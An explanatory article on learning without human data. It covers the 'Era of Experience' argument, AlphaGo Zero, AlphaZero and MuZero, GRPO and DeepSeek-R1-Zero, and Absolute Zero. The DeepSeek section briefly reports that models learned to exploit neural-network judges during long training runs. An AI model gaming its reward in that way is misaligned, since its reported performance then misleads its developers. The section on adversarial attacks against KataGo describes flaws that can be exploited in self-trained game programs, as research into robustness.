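# Can AI systems learn about the world without human guidance or imitation?

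## What does learning from first principles mean, and what do people still supply?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program acquires a skill by adjusting itself in response to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In most current systems, the part that adjusts is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. The data can come from people or from the program's own activity. Chat models such as ChatGPT learned first from a vast amount of mostly human writing, and their makers then refined them with sample answers and ratings. AlphaZero, a program that the London laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

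Learning from first principles means learning without human examples, labels or judgements in the training signal, the information that determines how the weights change. It is a matter of degree, since people always supply something. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of the game, a network and a definition of winning. Several new companies want to go much further and build systems that learn everything from their own experience.

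### Three ways to learn chess

Suppose engineers want a network to play chess and have a large database of games between masters. They can train it by imitation, so that it learns to reproduce the masters' moves. For each position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the master's move more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(a|s), where s is the position and a is the master's move. The value of −log p(a|s) is zero when the network gives the master's move a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

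The resulting network plays roughly as masters do, including their favourite openings and blind spots. Because different players make different mistakes, a network that imitates many of them may be steadier than any one of them. But if they all make the same mistake, the network learns it just as it learns good moves. Training does not take into account who wins, so the network would learn just as well to imitate masters who lost on purpose.

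Self-supervised learning needs no labels. For example, engineers can cover part of a recorded chess game and train a network to predict it from the rest, so the answers come from the recording itself. From games of random legal moves, the network could learn that a bishop stays on squares of one colour, but it would learn nothing about playing well. If the recordings are master games and the covered part is the next move, the training is the same as imitation. "Self-supervised" therefore describes where the answers come from, and people may still have made the data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a chat model, the model predicts the next piece of a text. This requires no labelling, but a person usually wrote the text.

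Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward, a number that the system's training increases. In chess, engineers might set the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network starts with random weights and plays badly. In a simple version of the method, it also keeps a value estimate, which is a prediction of the reward to come. Suppose the estimate in some position is 0.2 and the game ends in a win. The reward is 0.8 higher than predicted, so training makes the moves that followed more probable, in proportion to that difference. After a loss, the reward would have been 1.2 lower than predicted, and the same moves would have become less probable. This assigns credit crudely, since a blunder in a game that was won also becomes more probable. But over many thousands of games the blunder appears more often in defeats, and its probability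 falls. Training against a copy of the learner is a form of self-play, in which a system generates its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results.

Reinforcement learning can still rely on human judgment. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour from interaction with its environment. A chess program that learned from a teacher's score for each move would meet that definition, even though its reward would consist of human opinion. Makers of chat models do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where human raters' preferences between answers supply the reward. Judging how far a system learned from first principles therefore requires knowing where its data and reward came from.

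### What every learner has to be given

Six inputs recur, whatever the method:

- An architecture, meaning the layout of the network and of any machinery around it. A chess network that takes in the board as an eight-by-eight grid already has some geometry built into it.
- A learning rule, the procedure that turns an error or a reward into changes of the weights.
- An environment to act in, or a body of data to learn from. For chess this can be a simulator that applies the rules, a pile of recorded games, or both.
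- A reward, if the system has to act and not just predict.
- A verifier, a procedure that tests an answer without human judgement. A proof checker does this for formal mathematics and a program interpreter for code. In chess the rules settle who has won.
- Settings and a stopping point: the size of the network, the speed at which the weights change, the length of training.

The architecture and the learning rule influence which generalisations a system draws from its data. Any finite set of observations fits many generalisations. A thousand games in which rooks move in straight lines fit the rule that rooks always do so, and also the rule that they do so except in positions nobody has reached yet. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner needs one, and in an artificial system most of it comes from the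 designers' choices.

Human judgement also enters, less obviously, through the choice of settings. Engineers commonly try many configurations and keep the one that works best. If they judge this by results against strong human players, human skill has influenced the outcome even though the system never trained on human moves. The influence is small compared with that of a library of master games, but it is one reason to treat learning from first principles as a matter of degree.

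A system learns from scratch if its weights start as random numbers, with no earlier training. A system that starts from a pretrained language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, and this shapes whatever it learns next, even if people contribute nothing afterwards.

Chat models, AlphaZero and agents that learn from unlabelled video all depend on their designers, to different extents and in different places:

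| Input | Chat model | AlphaZero | Agent that learns from unlabelled video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | People | People | People |
| Learning rule | People | People | People |
| Environment or data | Mostly human-written text, plus sample answers | The rules, from people; the games, from self-play | Recordings that people chose and mostly filmed; a robot or simulator if it is to act |
| Reward | Human ratings, or automatic checks that people set up | Win, draw or loss, from people | None for prediction; people usually add a goal for action |
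| Verifier | Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers, for some tasks | The rules | The hidden parts of the recording, for predictions only |
| Settings and stopping point | People | People | People |

AlphaZero is the purest of these cases in that it saw no human play, but it also depended most on people to specify its world, which they did completely. It could try any line of play without real-world consequences, and every finished game had a clear result. Few problems outside games have these features. An agent that learns from video, by contrast, gets a great deal of information about the physical world, but its recordings do not determine what it should do there.

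### The argument that human data is a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is a chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press volume that George Konidaris is editing. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They write that reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and other tasks that engineers could simulate with a clear reward, but failed to extend to open-ended problems. Language models trained on human data then achieved that breadth, but Silver and Sutton argue that the field gave up systems' ability to discover knowledge for themselves in the process.

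They argue against relying on human data for several reasons. Most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system has already been used for training or soon will be. Existing human data also can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that lie beyond what people currently understand. Using a fixed procedure to produce artificial data does not help for long, in their view, because a learner that keeps improving will outgrow it. The data has to improve along with the learner, as data from the learner's own interaction with an environment does.

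Silver and Sutton extend the argument to rewards. If an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system cannot discover strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate. A chess teacher who marks down every early sacrifice will never train a pupil to make a sound one, though the pupil could eventually learn its value from the results of games. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured effects in the environment.

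The last argument concerns habits of thought. They write that a system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. To move beyond each of these, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles. Without testing ideas against the world in this way, a system would only repeat what people already believe.

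This argument makes a strong case that imitation alone has a limit. Silver and Sutton initially put it the same way, saying that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman ability on many important topics. The argument gives much weaker support to the idea that a system is better off without human data. The historical example even suggests the opposite, since the people who overturned Newtonian mechanics had studied it and combined what they learned with new observations.

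The same is true of AlphaProof, the chapter's main recent example. This Google DeepMind system proves theorems in a formal language and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof system. This is good evidence that a system can use trial and error to go well beyond the human examples it started with, but it doesn't show that AlphaProof could have succeeded without them.

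Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of autonomous learning possible. They add in a footnote that "Experience and human data are not exact opposites", and give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although its experience includes people. The "experience" in their title can therefore include human data. An agent that browsed the web for a year would be learning from experience, but because most of that experience would be human writing, it would fall well short of learning from first principles.

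Other researchers expect more from the approach that Silver and Sutton want to move beyond. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reported that some at Google DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe language models can go a long way. The disagreement is partly about whether trial and error can take a model beyond the head start it gets from pretraining on human text, or whether the habits it learns from that text persist. The chapter contains no experiment that would settle this.

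### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test the idea commercially, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). In a description of itself that Google Cloud (2026) included in a June announcement of a computing partnership, the company says it plans to build a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, from elementary motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. The company expects the system to rediscover and then surpass language, science, mathematics and technology, and compares the importance of such a result to that of Darwin's work.

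This goes well beyond the 2025 chapter, which left room for human data in a supporting role. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, rule out both pretraining and imitation. They are partners at Sequoia, one of the company's main investors, so their page is partly promotion. They also describe the learner as growing up in a world built to teach it, and somebody has to build that world. In *The Shape of the Ask*, the blogger rustj cites an April 2026 interview in which Silver included simulated experience among the sources of the next advance. A job listing, Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, suggests that the company is hiring people to work on this. If so, the environment row of the table will include a large human contribution, because the designers of a simulated universe decide what there is to discover in it.

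Sutton has reservations about simulators. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded another company, Oak Lab, which also wants agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they believe the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner must keep revising its approximations for as long as it runs. On this view, a system that had mastered a simulated universe would still have most of its learning left to do.

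Lack of money has not been the obstacle. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round (a company's first substantial funding) in European history (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sequoia and Lightspeed Ventures led the round, and Sovereign AI (2026), a British government initiative that invests in AI companies, is also a backer. Four of the six people who joined as "cofounders" by September had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind, three of them on the StarCraft program AlphaStar.

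A short search of research papers and news up to 7 October 2026 found no technical result from the company. The search could have missed one, or the company may not have published yet, since it is less than a year old. For now the superlearner is a stated aim, so evidence about how far such learning can go has to come from other systems.

### Learning facts and forming values

The company's promise to discover "all knowledge" includes both facts that can be deduced and facts that must be observed. The rules of chess determine every truth about chess, so a program with the rules and enough computing time could in principle work out any of them. The boiling point of a particular alcohol and the English word for a dog are contingent information, facts about one particular world that could have been different and that a learner has to observe. A superlearner with no access to human writing might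 invent a language, but it could not work out English by reasoning alone.

However, a learner can discover that it is wrong about either kind of fact. An illegal move fails, or a liquid boils at a different temperature than the learner predicted. Whether a system can learn such facts without human help depends largely on what it can observe or try, and how efficiently it learns from the outcome.

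A system's values are a separate question. They are the outcomes it pursues for their own sake, which are different from the "value estimate" in reinforcement learning, which is only a prediction. Suppose the engineers from the chess example swapped the signs of the reward, so that a loss counted 1 and a win −1. The new program would learn the same facts about how the pieces move and what counts as checkmate, but it would use them to get its own king mated. No observation of a chessboard would correct this, because the program would not be wrong about chess.

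Ineffable's method still requires this human input because in reinforcement learning, as Kahn explains, the person training the model sets the reward. A superlearner could therefore discover a great deal without being taught, while still pursuing a goal that a person chose. Success at learning facts would not settle whether a system could also develop goals, or even moral values, that nobody chose.

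## What have programs learned from the rules of a game alone?

The best evidence about learning without human examples comes from board games, much of it from programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019. The first, AlphaGo, learned Go partly by imitating human experts. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, and MuZero learned to plan ahead without using the rules.

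### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training loop. A network guides a search, the search chooses moves in games that the program plays against itself, and the network trains on those games.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It gives a probability p for each possible move and a value estimate v, which runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Both are meaningless at first because the network learns from scratch.

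Before each move, the program looks ahead with a tree search, which builds up a branching record of possible moves and replies. One search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step on the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

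Here s is the position, and N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a. Q(s,a) is the average value estimate those simulations reached, P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The sum is of the visits to all moves b available in the position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move is visited more.

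Suppose that c is 1 and that 16 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

For A, the second term is 0.6 × √16 / (1 + 11) = 0.20. B has the highest total, so the next simulation takes B and reaches a new position. Suppose the network estimates that position at −0.35 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average drops to (4 × 0.15 − 0.35) / 5 = 0.05, and its total drops to about 0.26. A's total is now about 0.31, so the simulation after that takes A.

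When the search ends, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities, written π. If the search stopped here, with 11, 5 and 1 visits, π would be 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06. In training games, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random according to π, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move has a chance of being tried.

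The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. It stores every position together with π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If v was 0.1 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third penalises large weights to discourage the network from memorising particular games, and the designers set its strength, λ.

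The second term has the same form as the imitation formula for the chess network in the previous section, except that the target is the result of the program's own search instead of a master's move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, because it looks at what could follow. By learning to predict the search result, the network becomes a better guide for the next search. This process stays tied to the facts because the rules determine who won each game, whatever the network predicted.

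### The comparison with human data

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the match conditions used against Lee.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It learned to predict the human player's move instead of the search result, with much less weight on predicting the winner. Its first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. It was also the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional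 games, but they list a higher error for it (0.207) than for AlphaGo Zero's network (0.177).

Since the two networks had the same design, this is good evidence that imitation limited playing strength. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so better examples might have raised that limit.

Human games could still have been a useful starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master, a program that beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, beat Master 89–11. Human games were therefore unnecessary for reaching this level, but the match does not show that they did harm, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and a different way of evaluating positions.

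AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know about Go, though in a different order. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn about ladders, long chains of forced captures that are among the first things human beginners learn.

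### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the parts of AlphaGo Zero's method that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had made eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting the board. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero didn't do it, even in Go. AlphaZero also predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, to allow for draws. The researchers trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go. They used the same settings for all three, except that they scaled the random noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

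DeepMind then played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The training times are short only because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated games in parallel. Stockfish relied on chess knowledge that people had written and refined over many years, and it examined about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 a second, because its network directed the search towards the most promising moves. During training, it discovered all 12 of the most common human openings on its own. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits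 AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

AlphaZero still used the rules throughout its search: to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise finished games. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, replaced all of these with a world model, a learned internal model that predicts how an environment will change. It has three connected parts:

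- h turns the observations so far into an internal state, a set of numbers that stands for the situation.
- g takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state.
- f takes an internal state and gives move probabilities and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does.

To search, MuZero applies h to the current position and then applies g repeatedly to simulate sequences of moves. In training, it takes a position from a past game, runs the model forward through the next five actions and compares its predictions with the actual rewards, the search results and later estimates of the outcome. The internal state only has to contain whatever helps to predict those quantities, so it doesn't need to resemble a board.

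MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games from screen images. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, a little above the previous record of 1,921%. In Go, its model stayed accurate enough to be useful in searches up to 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

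MuZero worked without the rules only when it planned, although people often describe it as learning without them. In planning, it had to predict what would happen next from what it had learned through experience. Whenever it made an actual move, the game software applied the rules and gave it the resulting position. The software also listed the legal moves in the current position and decided when the game was over and who had won.

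### Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's results don't show whether it came to understand chess as people do. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to complex ones, such as mobility (roughly, how freely the pieces can move).

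For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept from the network's internal activity:

concept(s) ≈ w · x(s) + b

Here x(s) is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for position s, and w and b are values that the probe learns. If the formula predicts the concept better from x(s) than the same kind of formula does from the network's raw input, the network has probably computed something related to the concept. McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for each layer and at many points during training to see when and where each concept appeared.

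McGrath and colleagues could recover many human concepts in this way. A large number appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing quickly. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the concepts. Early on, the best predictor was material, the count of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only much later. A second training run followed nearly the same course, which suggests that the game itself, and not just chance, influences the order in which a learner picks up concepts. But AlphaZero's preferences among openings developed differently from those of human players over the history of chess.

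McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this method has limits. A probe can show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The probes' reconstructions of concepts were also usually incomplete, and a probe can find only concepts that people have already defined.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people had not defined. Using spectral analysis, a mathematical way of breaking data into independent components, they found that AlphaZero's games contained features missing from human games. They then extracted new concepts from the network without human labels, using its training history to select complex positions. To test whether people could learn these concepts, they showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and the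 grandmasters got better at solving such positions.

The study included only four players, too few to establish how much people can learn from AlphaZero or how long the lessons would last. But the results suggest that at least some of what AlphaZero learned is useful, and that strong players didn't already know it but could understand it. Schut and colleagues note that one obstacle to learning more is that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides play as well as possible, whereas a person may prefer a slightly worse move that makes the game harder for a particular opponent.

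### Gaps in a superhuman player's knowledge

A program can beat every strong player it meets and still play some positions very badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders.

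The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had practised against the attacks, a defence called adversarial training.

The likely explanation is that self-play teaches a program about the positions that arise when it plays itself. If neither side steers towards a kind of position, the network gets little practice in evaluating it, and training doesn't penalize errors there. The search can't always make up for this, because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine. The rules of Go were enough to work out how to refute the attack, but KataGo had learned only an approximation of the right answers, which was poor for positions it had seldom seen.

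A professional who lost to the same simple trick a few times would probably work out what was happening. KataGo can keep losing to it because its weights do not change between games. The contest could still be called unfair, since few human champions have faced an opponent who spent millions of games studying them.

These attacks also affect how to interpret ratings. DeepMind reported its programs' strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means roughly a 75% chance of winning. An Elo rating measures typical results against a particular group of opponents, so a program can have a superhuman rating and still have a weakness that none of those opponents exploited.

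### Gary Marcus's objection

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it did nothing of the kind. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

What a system can do depends on its innate algorithms, its innate ways of representing things, its innate knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge, and only minimal algorithms, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights. AlphaGo Zero started with much more. Its programmers built in the tree search, the rules, the shape of the board and the symmetries of Go. They also used convolution, a network design that looks for the same patterns everywhere on the grid.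 Several members of the team knew the game very well, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

DeepMind's own figures support Marcus on how much these choices mattered. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rate the full program at 5,185 Elo and the same network without search at 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo. When they compared network designs on a fixed set of self-play games, using a newer kind of network from image recognition added more than 600 points, and combining the move probabilities and value estimate in a single network added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, mention the single network as one improvement but give most of the credit to the new learning algorithm. That algorithm removed the need for human games, but a good part of the program's strength came from other human design choices.

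Marcus contrasted AlphaZero with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari games, which had no built-in rules or tree search. He suspected the simpler system would have failed at Go, though he had no test to cite. He also predicted that a system that could play both video games and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either had.

MuZero is a good test of that prediction, and the result is mixed. Its single algorithm learned both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, since its search did not use the games' rules. This counts against the idea that the rules had to be innate for planning to work. But MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network, and it added a built-in component that predicts the next internal state. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score when Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced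 its search-based learning with a method that used no search.

MuZero's designers also used human knowledge of chess in a smaller way. They gave it the last 100 positions in chess, compared with eight in Go, so that it could predict draws correctly. In chess, 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move can lead to a draw. MuZero had to learn the effect of this rule, but people who knew the rule had made sure it had the information it needed.

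Marcus is therefore right that these programs were not blank slates. His objection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that they learned to play well without human examples. AlphaZero's designers programmed in how a knight moves, but not when a knight is worth more than a rook. They also gave it tree search, a general procedure for looking ahead that needs a way to judge positions in order to play well. AlphaZero learned to judge them from its own games. Even the search settings involved little human skill at Go, because DeepMind had tuned them automatically to improve AlphaGo Zero's results in self-play.

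His more lasting point is that AlphaZero's success suggests its methods may suffice for games with two players, opposed interests, no chance and no hidden information. That success gives much less reason to expect the methods to work elsewhere. MuZero extended the range to single-player video games, but Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it does not directly address games such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards.

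### Why games suit self-play

Games give a learner a perfect simulator. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play AlphaZero's 44 million training games, but a computer can apply the rules almost instantly. The simulator also lets a program try a move, take it back and try another. MuZero plans with its own model, so it needs the simulator less for planning, but it still needs an environment in which to gather experience. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, which is over ten years at normal speed. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and reached a median score of 731%. Even 39 days is a long time for a robot to practise one task by trial and error.

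Games also have a clear result, although defining it for Go took some work. Under the rules people use, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. Human players can agree on which stones are dead, but a program that starts with random moves cannot. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position, and returned to Chinese rules for matches. A mistake in the scoring rule would have affected all later training, because the program had no other information about what counted as winning.

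Self-play also supplies an opponent of matching strength. If a beginner plays only champions, it loses every game, and the results don't show which of its moves were better. A copy of the learner is beatable at every stage and improves as the learner does. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best version before it replaced that version in generating training games. But a copy shares the learner's blind spots and so will not expose them, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so a system that learns them needs another source of suitably difficult problems.

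## Can language models improve in mathematics and code without more human data?

Like board games, mathematics and programming have the advantage that a computer can often check the result. A program can compare an exam answer with the known one, and an interpreter, the software that runs code, shows what the code prints. Some researchers use problems that people wrote, while others train a model to invent its own. Nearly all of them start from a language model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

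### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a language model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program scores the answer. The model gets no worked solution to copy, so it can reach the answer in any way that succeeds. Training also requires a rule for turning scores into changes to the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a common one called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

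An older method trained a second network, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each answer i then gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

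Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

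If only one of the 16 answers had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

GRPO also limits how far the weights can move at once. For each answer, training tries to increase

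min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2, a right answer in the example can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, so making it more than 20% more probable in one round doesn't increase its contribution further. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

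### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. Simple rules computed the reward, which gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The team did not use a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

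Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though no example at this stage had shown it how. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step. But people influenced the result in other ways. For example, accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

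R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, whose training began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The first intermediate version of R1 scored only 59.0% on the American competition. After further training, the finished R1 reached 79.8%, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, well below R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1 was far better than R1-Zero at competitive programming and at following instructions.

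These figures give weak support to Silver and Sutton's view that human examples can hold a learner back. The two models' training differed in many respects, and Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop to the small number of examples they used.

R1-Zero was also far from learning from first principles. People had collected the questions it practised on, along with their answers. Before that, DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues write that this material contained many examples of reasoning, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the model may also have learned indirectly from other chat models.

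### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written questions. In their method, one language model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a Python program p and an input i.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects the task if the program fails, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output, o = p(i).
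3. The same model tries to work out a missing part of the task, and the interpreter checks its answer.
4. Both the proposal and the solution receive a reward, and training adjusts the weights for both roles.

Suppose the program reverses a list and removes the first item, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output [2, 1]. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that fits. The interpreter would accept [1, 2, 9] here, since it gives the same output as the original input. In an induction task, the model gets a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

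The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer. Wrong answers lose 0.5, and badly formatted ones lose 1. To score a valid proposal, the model tries the task several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed:

- proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- proposer's reward = 1 − s otherwise

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. The formula therefore gives the most to tasks the model solves only rarely, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

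They supplied only one task at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have begun without it. They tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which had appeared in this training. Each score below is the average of a model's coding average and its mathematics average. Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, and "3B" means three billion weights.

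| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7B Coder model improved more in mathematics (15.2 points) than in coding (5.0 points), although it had practised only on code.

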